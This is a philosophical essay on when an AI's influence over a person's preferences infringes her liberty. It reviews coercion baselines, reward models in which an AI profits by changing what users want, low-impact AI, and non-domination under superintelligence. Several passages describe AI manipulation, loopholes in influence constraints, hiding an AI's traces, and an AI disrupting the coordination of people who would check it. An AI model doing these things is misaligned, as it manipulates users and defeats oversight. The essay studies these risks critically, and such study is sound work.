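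These versions have different implications for the original cases. Without A there would have been no boxes, so B couldn't have chosen the $500,000, and under the strict version A's generous offer seems to infringe her liberty. The lenient version permits the offer, but it also permits A's influence in the career case if B turns out to like plumbing. The best fix is probably to apply the strict version only to choices that B would have faced without A. She would have had to pick a career anyway, and would have picked blogging, so A has infringed her liberty in that case. Offering her the boxes doesn't infringe it, because she would never have had to pick a box without A.

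With that repair, the view gets both cases right without relying on what A intended or how its influence worked. It also gives A a definite instruction to work out what B would have done without A and not disturb that. But it is difficult to say what "without A" means.

### Threats, offers and the normal course of events

Philosophers have argued about this kind of comparison since Robert Nozick published an essay on coercion in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account. A coercer credibly tells someone that an act will bring a consequence that makes the act less attractive than refraining, and the victim refrains partly to avoid that consequence. In the career case, A tells B nothing, so on this account A doesn't coerce her. But Nozick also needed a baseline to distinguish threats from offers.

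A threat and an offer can have the same form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell which it is, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with what Nozick called the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent who says "no money, no holiday" is only making an offer, because people don't normally get a holiday without paying for it.

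"Normal" and "expected" can each refer to what is predicted or to what is morally expected, though. In Nozick's best-known case, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to spare him today's beating if he performs some task. Compared with what is predicted, the proposal is an offer, because the slave would have been beaten anyway. But it is a threat compared with what is morally expected, because nobody should be beating him. Nozick thought it was a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes another of his cases, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict his dose for $20 says that from now on the addict must also do something disagreeable. Morally, we can suppose, the supplier should sell him nothing. Nozick thought this was a threat too, but here it is a threat compared with what is predicted, which is that the addict would get his dose for $20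 alone.

Nozick resolved such conflicts by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, and the addict would rather have his usual deal. This works when the other party can't control the recipient's preferences. But if A could make B prefer being managed, it could also change the baseline by which we judge its management.

Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide in every case, which makes matters worse. Electricity customers would prefer free electricity, so on his view a company that cuts off people who don't pay would be threatening them.

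Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline instead. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights, and it coerces her if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. A can't move this baseline by changing what B wants. But David Zimmerman objected in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) that a moral baseline doesn't connect properly with the idea that coercion undermines freedom. I think he was right. Police who threaten to arrest a burglar don't violate his rights, but they do make him less free to burgle. A moral baseline also makes freedom depend on prior moral judgments, as Miller's view did.

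### A model of changing preferences

Nozick compared a single proposal with a single course of events. If A can change what B wants, we need to make the comparison for a whole series of acts and decide which of B's successive preferences to judge the result by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model for this purpose, the dynamic reward Markov decision process.

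An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent making choices one after another. At each step the agent picks an act, the act changes the state of the world with certain probabilities, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The dynamic version has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, *s*
- a set of cognitive states of the person, θ, covering anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and moods
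- a set of acts, *a*
- a rule giving the probability of each next pair (*s*′, θ′) after act *a* in the pair (*s*, θ)
- a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

So B can score the same event differently depending on whether she wants to be a blogger or a plumber, and A's actions help determine which she wants to be.

The model also needs a baseline. The inaction policy is the rule of always choosing an act that counts as doing nothing. If A follows it, B's cognitive states will still change over time, with certain probabilities, and Carroll and colleagues call this the natural reward evolution. A policy influences B's reward if

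P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

This is narrower than influence in general, because A might change what B does without changing how she evaluates anything. But it includes side effects as well as deliberate steering.

In the paper's main example, A can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. He scores A's acts as follows:

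| | A does nothing | A shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose A maximises Bob's satisfaction as it arises, so that at each step the score comes from Bob as he is then. He starts in his natural state. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories every time costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one, for a total of

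−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

Over two steps, A gets 20 by doing nothing and 0 by changing Bob. Over three steps, it gets 30 by doing nothing and 100 by changing Bob, and over ten steps it gets 100 and 800 respectively. A takes the loss from changing Bob only once, but the benefit keeps adding up over every further step A counts.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back to the first state. If A can get a higher average reward after changing the person than it can without changing her, then A will do best to change her, provided it looks far enough ahead. The careers service had the same incentive to change what B wanted.

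Making A short-sighted doesn't solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait pleases a reader immediately but then makes her trust the recommendations less. An A that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it because it predicts the loss of trust.

The score of −100 might be too mild if Bob in his natural state really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, he would have to score the first exposure below −800 to stop A. But if he is allowed to adjust his scores to get his way, Bob the conspiracy theorist must be allowed to do the same, and neither would ever have a reason to stop adjusting.

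The paper uses the same numbers in a second example. Diana is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer, A, to nudge her into exercising. Once she is energised, she wants it to nudge her, even when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from A would be happy for A to nudge Diana, although the two cases are mathematically identical. If those people are right, no formula that uses only the scores and probabilities can give the right answer in both cases. The cases presumably differ in something the model leaves out, such as whether what A says is true.

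### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that A might pursue. The objectives differ in how far ahead A looks, what limits A faces, and which version of B does the scoring.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | B at each step, as she is then | A gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | B as she is at the end | A can turn her into someone who approves of whatever it did |
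| Initial reward | B as she was at the start | A may stop her from changing her mind, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | B as she would have been at each step if A had done nothing | A may still change her for the worse, and ignores any improvement in her values that it could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | B at each step, but A may not alter how her evaluations develop | A may have almost nothing left to do |
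| Myopic reward | B as she is now, about the next step only | A still chooses clickbait, and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of B, whom A's designers treat as correct | Somebody has to pick that version, and A may still turn B into a different one |
| ParetoUD | Every version of B that A could bring about | Inaction may be the only policy that they all accept |

A recommender system that learns from clicks over a long period is close to real-time reward in this table. Chatbots trained on people's comparisons of finished answers are closer to final reward, which may help explain why they flatter their users. Under final reward, A would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if it had only one step, because Bob gives the score after A has changed him.

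The natural shifts objective, the constrained objective and ParetoUD deserve a closer look because all of them depend on comparing A's policy with inaction.

**Natural shifts reward.** A predicts how B's evaluations would have developed if A had done nothing, and uses those evaluations to score what it actually does. This protects Bob, because without A he would have stayed in his natural state, where he hates conspiracy theories. Path-specific objectives that hold B's preferences at a default work in much the same way.

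The natural shifts objective fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he will keep the ambition but won't pursue it. If his AI assistant motivates him to become a poet, he will hate the life. The objective scores every step by the preferences he would have had without the assistant, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Once he is a poet, Derek would score each step at −10, but his score isn't counted. It seems odd to protect someone's liberty by overruling his actual preferences in favor of ones he would have had.

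**Constrained real-time reward** does count B's present opinion, but A may use only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. This is the formal counterpart of the strict version of the view. In most of the paper's examples, the best policy that meets the constraint is to do nothing. If telling B about the plumbing apprenticeship would change what she wants, A may not tell her, even if she asks.

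The constraint is strict, but it has a loophole because it covers only the probabilities of B's cognitive states. Suppose B would have a 0.3 chance of coming to want plumbing if A did nothing, and A is short of a plumber 30% of the time. A could make B want plumbing whenever it is short of a plumber, and make sure she doesn't want it otherwise. Her chance of wanting plumbing would still be 0.3, so by the paper's definition A wouldn't have influenced her, even though A would have decided every time whether she wanted it.

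**ParetoUD.** The name is short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable version of B expects at least as much from it, by her own scoring, as from inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

A version of B is reachable if some policy available to A could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, A has to choose one that it can't improve for one version of B without making things worse for another. This is a demanding form of the lenient version, since it requires A to leave B no worse off by any standards she could come to hold. Unlike the constrained objective, it lets A influence B when all the versions of her agree that the result is at least as good.

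They often won't agree. Suppose A shows Bob conspiracy theories at each step with probability *q*. Bob in his natural state scores each step at

10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10 − 110*q*

which is less than 10 for any *q* above zero. He therefore vetoes every policy except inaction, however much the conspiracy theorist would gain. Since Diana's numbers are the same, she vetoes even an occasional nudge to exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing but inaction passes, that may be a reason to reconsider building the system at all. That's reasonable for a recommender system, but it's not much help to an A that already exists.

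The requirement also gets harder to meet as A becomes more capable, because a more persuasive A can reach more versions of B. Suppose B is diabetic, and A could convince her that insulin is poison. Even if A has no intention of doing so, the version of B who believes this is reachable and gets a veto, so A may not help the real B get her insulin.

ParetoUD is also sometimes too permissive. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. A can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because every version of Charlie prefers him to drink two units rather than one. Yet his own score falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries constantly and still misses his target. Each version compares the amounts Charlie drinks while holding its own level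 of worry fixed, so the comparison leaves out the worry that A caused.

### Replacing inaction with other limits

In a later paper, *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) abandon inaction as the standard. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, which makes alignment trivial. They hold that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that the sensible aim is to govern it.

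They divide a person's preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A should improve her well-being, within limits on how it may change her. One limit is on conflict between the layers, added up over time:

D(θ₀) + γD(θ₁) + γ²D(θ₂) + … ≤ ε

D measures how strongly B's layers disagree at each step, γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict A may allow. A could break this limit by getting B a better-paid job to support her family if the hours kept her away from them. Under a second limit, B as she is at the end must not think that a readily available alternative would have been much better.

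Neither limit refers to what B would have done without A, so A is free to tell her about the apprenticeship. But if A is thorough, it can satisfy both limits in the career case by choosing a career that fits B's values, or by changing her values to fit plumbing, so that she later approves of the result. The second limit relies on the judgment of B's final self, who is also the judge under the final reward objective and the version of B that A has had the most time to influence.

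Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and how far a system shifts someone's preferences. These limits may well rule out the career case, but the limit on preference shifts again requires a baseline. If B was already losing interest in blogging, we have to decide whether to measure the shift from what she wants today or from what she would have come to want without the agent.

### Silent now, or never built

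Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. In the clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as the default because a recommender based on upvotes would show it. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a more definite baseline, the world in which people never successfully switched the AI on. Their aim is to make a powerful AI safe by having it do its task without changing much else. It maximises

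U = *u* − μR

where *u* is how well it does its task, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ is the weight of the penalty. To give the baseline a clear meaning, they imagine that the signal switching the AI on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the world given that the signal got through with the world given that it didn't.

The worlds with and without the AI will always differ, if only in where a few atoms are. One of their proposals therefore describes each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts.

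We can apply the same idea to B. Suppose a local paper listed apprenticeships before A existed, but it closed because everyone started asking A instead. If nobody had built A, B would have had a 0.5 chance of becoming a plumber. The table adds this figure to the earlier example.

| What A does | B's chance of becoming a plumber | Compared with silence now | Compared with A never built |
|---|---|---|---|
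| Tells her now | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Waits a month | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Says nothing | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

If silence is the baseline, A respects B's liberty only by saying nothing. But if the baseline is that A was never built, silence makes B more likely to blog, so A should wait a month before telling her. That would be a strange way to respect her liberty, since no one, including B, has a reason to want her to hear a month late. The figures match only because the delay happens to do as much harm as the newspaper's closure did.

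The never-built baseline stops A from ignoring the effects of its own past, but it becomes harder to use the longer A has existed. After thirty years, A would have to work out which school B would have gone to, whom she would have met, and perhaps whether her parents would have met.

The world without A might also still contain an AI. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably try to switch the AI on again. If they couldn't, they might build another. If that other AI would have secretly made B a plumber, A could do the same and match the baseline perfectly. It is a poor excuse for a person who manages someone's life to say that somebody else would have done it, and it is no better for A.

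The choice of facts to compare matters too. If the comparison includes the number of plumbers in the town but not who they are, A could turn B into a plumber and a would-be plumber into a blogger without penalty. To protect individuals, the comparison would have to include facts about each person's life, but then almost anything useful A did would count as an impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise a version of this problem. They consider starting with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI becomes useful. But there may be no setting at which the AI is both useful and safe, because the mere news that it had done something might affect economic policy or the future of AI research. The AI might then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

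They suggest exempting the AI's messages from the penalty, which would let it give useful advice without being able to change the world in other ways. They say this doesn't make the messages themselves safe. That is a serious gap for B's liberty, because A could steer her mostly by talking to her.

They also propose defining low impact as being hard to detect. An AI can't have changed much if someone who examined the evidence fifty years later could barely tell whether it had ever been on. They recommend keeping the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is active. Concealment makes sense as a way to prevent a catastrophe, but it conflicts with the idea that A should influence people openly. B would rather know that A exists, but an A that minimised its traces would have a reason not to tell her.

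Foresight creates a further difficulty. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly as a result, and she wins. They say this shouldn't count as high impact because the AI couldn't have predicted it. That reason wouldn't apply to an AI that could predict how breakfast would affect his vote, and such an AI would be choosing between candidates whatever it served.

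Small impacts can also add up. If each of a thousand AIs shifts B's chance of becoming a plumber by 0.0005 in the same direction, together they shift it by 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein would deal with this by making each AI indifferent to the others' outputs, but they call this a patch rather than a general solution.

### When people rely on A

Suppose B has relied on A to remind her of her appointments for ten years. One evening A says nothing, in order to respect her liberty. She misses a meeting the next morning and loses a client. If we compare A's silence with inaction, A has changed nothing, because silence is inaction. If we compare it with a world without A, B has lost something, because she would have kept a diary. If we compare it with what B had every reason to expect, A has let her down badly.

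The course handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's reply to Nozick. Frankfurt compared a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. He rejected the normal course of events as a baseline because a shopkeeper who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were used to being, yet he is making them a poorer offer, not threatening them. Frankfurt made an exception for people in the proposer's power. If someone can't readily get a thing elsewhere and would be seriously harmed without it, refusing to supply it except at an unfair price amounts to a threat.

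A demands nothing from B when it stays silent about her appointments, so its silence isn't a threat. But the rest of Frankfurt's exception explains why withdrawing help can matter so much. A could stop reminding B after giving some notice if she could easily go back to a diary, but it couldn't reasonably close a town's only hospital overnight and claim to have left everyone alone.

We could therefore define inaction as carrying on with whatever A has led people to expect. That fits Nozick's drug supplier, and the reminders would continue. But it would also count the slave-owner's daily beatings of his slave as inaction. If A has been steering B's career for years, we should expect A to continue, and this standard would count that as leaving her alone.

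Zimmerman's discussion of unfair job offers suggests a correction. In his example, an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job for very low pay. The job is better than having nothing. But if the employer is also stopping people from building the boats that would take them to better work, Zimmerman compares the offer with what the person could get without that hindrance. By that comparison, the offer is bad, and he calls it coercive.

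For A, the baseline would be what B has reason to expect, minus any special interference by A. A would then have to continue the reminders and stop the steering. I think this is the most sensible of the baselines, but to use it we must first sort A's past conduct into help and interference. The strict version of the view was attractive because we seemed able to do that sorting by making the comparison.

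### Manipulation by others

The natural reward evolution is natural only in the sense that A didn't cause it. Even a perfect way of subtracting A's influence would leave in place the influence of advertisers, employers, B's relatives and anyone else who affects her.

Suppose a neighbour shows Bob conspiracy theories every day, so Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and will remain one if A does nothing. Under the natural shifts objective, Bob the conspiracy theorist scores every step. He gives A −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing him more, so A should join in. The constrained objective gives the same result, because joining in doesn't change how his evaluations develop and earns the highest score. Both objectives protected Bob when A was the only threat to him, but here A scores highest on both by helping the neighbour.

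ParetoUD wouldn't let A join in as long as A could still return Bob to his natural state, because Bob would object in that state. But it might also prevent A from helping him. If the conspiracy theorist hates being argued with even more than being ignored, he will veto any attempt to show him that the theories are false, and A will have to stay silent while the neighbour carries on.

The low-impact approach has the same bias. If A exposed a firm that was manipulating millions of people, A would receive an enormous penalty because its impact would be enormous compared with a world in which nobody had built A.

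This restraint has some merit, because an A that felt entitled to undo every influence it disapproved of would soon be managing everyone's opinions, and it could always say that it was only removing someone else's manipulation. But if A knows that the neighbour is deceiving Bob and could tell Bob so in a sentence, its silence helps the neighbour, so the restraint isn't neutral.

A could instead compare B's choice with the one she would have made if nobody had manipulated her. A would then need an account of manipulation and a reliable picture of how B's life would have gone without it. A would also be judging her by how her desires came about rather than by what she would have done without A.

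Starting from how B's situation changes may be a mistake. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson observes that most accounts of coercion since Nozick's start there, and that this is why they need a baseline. Older writers such as Aquinas and Kant paid more attention to the power that lets one party impose its decisions on another. We can ask how much power A has over B, and who can limit it, without knowing what B would have done if A had never existed.

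## Freedom as non-domination

The republican idea of freedom as non-domination focuses on the power one person has over another rather than how they use it. Philip Pettit, who has defended the idea since the 1990s, takes Roman slavery as his model of unfreedom because a slave depended on his master's will even if the master was indulgent.

### Pettit's account

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) begins with a single choice between several options. One person interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it to them, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Replacing an option usually means attaching a penalty to it, since blogging with a fine is a different option from blogging. In Pettit's example of domination without interference, an employer could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets her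 say what she likes at election time, so she can speak only because her employer allows it.

A power to interfere with someone doesn't dominate that person if they control it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, repeats Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less. The man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. If he asks for the key tonight and she refuses, she interferes with him, but on terms that he set and can change. If she kept the key because she had decided that drinking was bad for him, she would dominate him, even if she were right.

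Control over the more powerful party has to come from something other than that party's goodwill. A kindly master may be very unlikely to turn cruel, but his slave is safe only while he stays kind. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, therefore ask for protection that would hold whatever the more powerful party came to want.

Since nobody can have complete protection, Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" to decide how much is enough. B has enough protection if she can look other people in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test covers the basic liberties, the choices that people need to flourish in their society and that everyone can exercise at the same time. Pettit includes managing one's own affairs, so choosing a career presumably counts. The result depends on whether B has reason to be afraid, not on whether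 she is afraid. If A could have rearranged her life at will for years, she was unfree during those years, even if she felt fine and only found out later.

On this view, B was already unfree in the career case before A moved the advert, and she would have been just as subject to A if it had never moved anything. Her freedom doesn't depend on why A chose a wet Monday or what she would have done without A. It also doesn't depend on whether A tells her about the apprenticeship, waits or stays silent, so long as these acts don't themselves interfere. If A is concerned for her liberty, it should instead put its power under her control.

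Pettit adds that an agent must know about its power to dominate. This partly supports the commenter in 2014 who blamed A's knowledge for the whole problem, because an ignorant A could have the same effect on B without dominating her. But A can't avoid dominating B just by declining to make predictions. If it could work out B's odds in a second whenever it wanted, it already has the power in any sense that she should care about.

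### What A must be able to do

We still have to decide which powers matter. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes an early definition of Pettit's, on which interference is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's situation of choice. An ordinary offer, such as A's offer of the two boxes, isn't interference, because B can turn it down and do whatever she could have done before. Honest persuasion isn't interference either, because it removes no options and misrepresents nothing. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) points out that Pettit also accepts nudging if it isn't unduly manipulative or deceptive.

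The career case is harder to classify. Pettit counts manipulating someone's understanding of an option as misrepresenting it, so the wet Monday may count as misrepresentation. But the leaking pipe gave B a more accurate idea of plumbing, so it's hard to see how it interfered with her choice of career.

Usually this makes no difference, because an A that can burst pipes at will can also do much worse. But suppose A can only talk, and its designers have made it unable to mislead anyone. It can still choose whether B's chance of becoming a plumber is 0.3 or 0.8. On Pettit's definition, A can't interfere with her, so it doesn't dominate her.

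Schmidt uses a broader idea, alien control, which A has over B if A has the power to influence B's life and B doesn't control that power. This covers an A that can only talk, but it also seems to cover B's eloquent sister and almost anyone else B listens to. Schmidt thinks that small powers to nudge can add up to significant control if they affect enough areas of someone's life, which suggests that the sister is harmless because her influence is limited. So we still have to sort influences, but only when deciding which powers need a check, not each time A speaks.

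### Sparrow on friendly superintelligence

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's account to machines far more intelligent than people. It starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we're lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly. Sparrow replies that a pet with a kind owner is still a pet, and he considers several ways in which a friendly AI might be thought to leave people free.

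It might interfere only when that was in people's interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.

A superintelligence might instead ask people what they want and then do it, as a civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he holds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to its citizens and justify itself in terms they accept. If they aren't convinced, they must be able to stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any such attempt, so it would listen only for as long as it wanted to.

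Sparrow thinks people would be unfree under a superintelligence even if its designers could guarantee that it would never want to act against them, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. Their freedom would be secure only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would be a genuine agent. People would also be stuck with the machine's fixed idea of their interests if that idea turned out to be wrong. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

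Pettit has made a distinction similar to the one between never wanting to do harm and being unable to want to, though that difference looks rather thin. Simpson notes that Pettit accepts an internal check if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. Unlike a man who merely prefers the stairs, a man terrified of lifts can't follow B into one. If A's limits were like the phobia, A might not dominate B. But whoever could alter those limits would then have power over B, so she would need protection from A's designers.

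Sparrow's argument also assumes that people couldn't remove a superintelligence. He takes this assumption from the literature on superintelligence, where he says it is an article of faith. If people could keep the ability to remove one, his argument would be a reason to do so rather than a reason not to build one.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also condemn God. If God had at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI, people couldn't remove God from power, even if God consulted them before acting, and they couldn't meet God as equals. God's goodness wouldn't help, since Sparrow has said that benevolence isn't enough. We also can't say that an agent must be able to want evil, because believers don't usually think God is less of an agent for being unable to want it. Luck concludes that anyone who accepts Sparrow's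 argument should hope that God doesn't exist.

Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion, and suggests that they give up the premise that we should want to be completely free. In one future Luck imagines, humanity has a friendly AI that can't act against human interests. People grow decadent and fearful, and destroy or dominate all other sentient life to protect their luxuries. In another, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops people from doing this. The second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks it is better.

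Luck also mentions Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because eliminating it would deprive the children of good care and intimacy. The conclusion is that we should want optimal rather than maximal freedom. People would have as much freedom as possible under an agent that could interfere with them but did so only when it was right to.

Luck accepts that the AI would dominate people and that they would be less free, but argues that the loss may be worth it. It may well be, since few people value their own freedom above preventing the destruction of all other life. But someone who accepts the trade should admit that B has given up some freedom, and shouldn't describe A's rule as a higher kind of liberty.

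"Optimal freedom" also mixes two ideas of freedom. An A that rarely uses its power gives B more freedom from interference, as an indulgent master does, but no more freedom from domination. To reduce its domination, A would have to give up some of its power, for instance by keeping only the ability to stop people from attacking other civilisations. An AI with that one power would do just as well in Luck's second future, so the example doesn't justify giving A power over B's career.

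The comparison with parents is no better for this purpose. Children grow up, and until then teachers, relatives and courts can intervene if parents treat them badly. A's power over B would have no end date, and if A is stronger than every court, B has only A's word that A interferes for the right reasons. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

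### Simpson's three masters

Simpson argues that nobody could be free in Pettit's sense, even in a world without AI. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with him alone, though any two could do it together. If one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave depends on the goodwill of each of those two. Simpson thinks that if all three were benevolent, the slave would still do what he wants only by their joint permission, and would still be wise to stay on good terms with them. Only one master's attitude differs between the two cases, and on Pettit's account a master's good attitude doesn't make anyone free.

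Ordinary people are in the same position as this slave, because enough of their neighbours could always join together against them. Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well. All the villagers have come to reject caste, and he no longer thinks about being attacked. But only the villagers' own convictions prevent them from attacking him.

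Pettit can't simply deny that a group can have power before it forms. He relies on the state to protect B from her neighbours, and on the people to protect her from the state by being ready to resist it. But the people also have that power only because they could act together if they needed to. Simpson concludes that B is unfree either way, because her neighbours dominate her if unformed groups can have power, and nobody controls the state if they can't.

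Lovett and Pettit reply that not every group that might form has the power to act. Suppose B jogs through a park every evening, and any two people who live nearby could attack her together. Even if two of them want to, each has to know that the other does, and know that the other knows it. They also need an obvious plan, such as where and when to meet. In a healthy society, it's dangerous to ask people whether they would join an attack. Until two people meet these conditions, they might acquire power over her, but they don't have it yet.

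Lovett and Pettit call a group that does meet the conditions a capable team. They imagine a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the white customers know that if one of them told her to leave, the rest would back him up, so they dominate her even if nobody says a word. The citizens of a healthy democracy may likewise be a capable team against an abusive government, because they remember successful protests and have organisations that would call new ones. These traditions of protest also make it hard for anyone to raise a mob against B.

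This is a good reply for most groups of people, but it is little comfort to the slave with three masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that the masters might combine so easily that he has reason to fear them. They say he fears future domination and isn't suffering it yet, but he would presumably behave much the same in either case.

### A master that needs no allies

The reply doesn't help B against A, because A needs no partner and so doesn't have to find out whether anyone shares its aims, or risk exposure by asking. Lovett and Pettit also note that a team has a will only about the few matters its members happen to agree on, whereas an individual has a lasting will that covers an open-ended range of situations. In this respect A is much more like a single master than a crowd of strangers.

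In a footnote, Simpson discusses a closer comparison, Matthew Kramer's gentle giant, who has overwhelming power but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates the people nearby without making them any less free. Simpson replies that such a giant wouldn't make Pettit's kind of freedom impossible in general, because there are no giants, and a state could protect people from one, as in Lilliput. But A would be a giant of this kind, and if it were stronger than the state, the state couldn't restrain it.

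A would also change what groups of people can do. Two would-be muggers are harmless to B largely because neither knows about the other. If A knew about both, it could easily introduce them, and so turn almost any potential team into a capable one. It could also stop the people who are supposed to keep it in check from working together. They need to know that others would join them, and if A carries their messages and summarises their news, it can influence whether they find out. Thousands of people might want A gone, but they have very little power over it if each believes that nobody else does.

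Simpson thinks we should give up the demand for external control and accept that people's freedom depends partly on one another's virtue. On this view, if virtuous neighbours leave B free, a virtuous A might too. But people have to trust their neighbours to some extent to live among them, whereas nobody has to create a new agent that requires much greater trust. B's neighbours also depend on her and on one another in many ways, which gives them some reason to behave well even when their virtue fails, while A might not depend on anyone.

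### Independence and inferiority

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, propose an idea of freedom between Pettit's and the view that freedom is the absence of interference. They agree with Pettit that constraints must be robustly absent, so A's unused power can still make B unfree, but they don't share his exception for constraints that aren't arbitrary. Suppose B isn't a qualified plumber, and her town votes to let only qualified plumbers fit gas boilers. On Pettit's view, the law doesn't make her unfree if she has an adequate share of control over it, whereas List and Valentini's view implies that she is unfree to fit boilers, however good the law is.

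List and Valentini's view has the merit of making clear that even justified control can reduce freedom. Critics often object that Pettit must deny that imprisonment under a properly controlled law always makes the prisoner unfree. List and Valentini could call the prisoner unfree and still think it right to enforce the law.

The drawback is that for almost anything B might do, somebody could possibly stop her. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, argue that if mere possibilities count, unfreedom is everywhere and nobody can achieve the ideal. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, also thinks the ideal is impossible, because it tries to avoid a trade-off between the absence of interference and protection against it. He thinks republican freedom may be possible, but its standard of protection is too vague to be sure. B's town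 would face this trade-off with A, since a law that stopped A from interfering with B would probably also limit what she could ask A to do.

Niko Kolodny objects instead that the main thing wrong with having a master is being another person's inferior, and that we should object to this inferiority rather than to a loss of freedom. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, people can be inferior to someone who has power over them, who merely has more power over others than they do, or who enjoys more regard for no good reason. On this view, the parties must be natural persons and must register the difference in some way.

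This may explain well what is wrong with having a human master, but it doesn't fit the career case. B has no idea that A exists, so she can't register its superior power, and A isn't a natural person. Kolodny does accept that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, which is the complaint B would need to make. His own complaint applies more naturally to the people who own A.

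### Who has the power

If A is merely a tool, it can't dominate anyone, but its owners may use it to dominate people. Hamilton argues that this already happens with the algorithms that choose which adverts and social media posts people see. They affect what users do and think, and users have very little power to hold the algorithms or the companies to account. The same systems allow executives and foreign groups to influence elections. National governments struggle to stop this because the companies operate across borders and change their products quickly.

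In Hamilton's first example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window, because otherwise adverts for rings would appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. He adapts his behaviour to a power he doesn't control, but he can avoid its effects with two clicks. Hamilton's worry about algorithms influencing people's thoughts is more serious, because people can't easily guard against a change they don't notice.

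Hamilton also reports a contrary argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think algorithms could reduce domination when they replace officials, because algorithms have no will to impose and leave less room for discretion. They add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise the algorithm may pass on the will of its creators.

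That argument is much more convincing for a fixed rule about loans than for an agent that predicts what people will do and chooses its acts accordingly. Even if A has no will, its owners have the power instead, so B is no freer. If A does have a will, B may have two masters, because the owners can give A orders and A may not follow them. Making A perfectly obedient would free B from A but make her even more subject to its owners.

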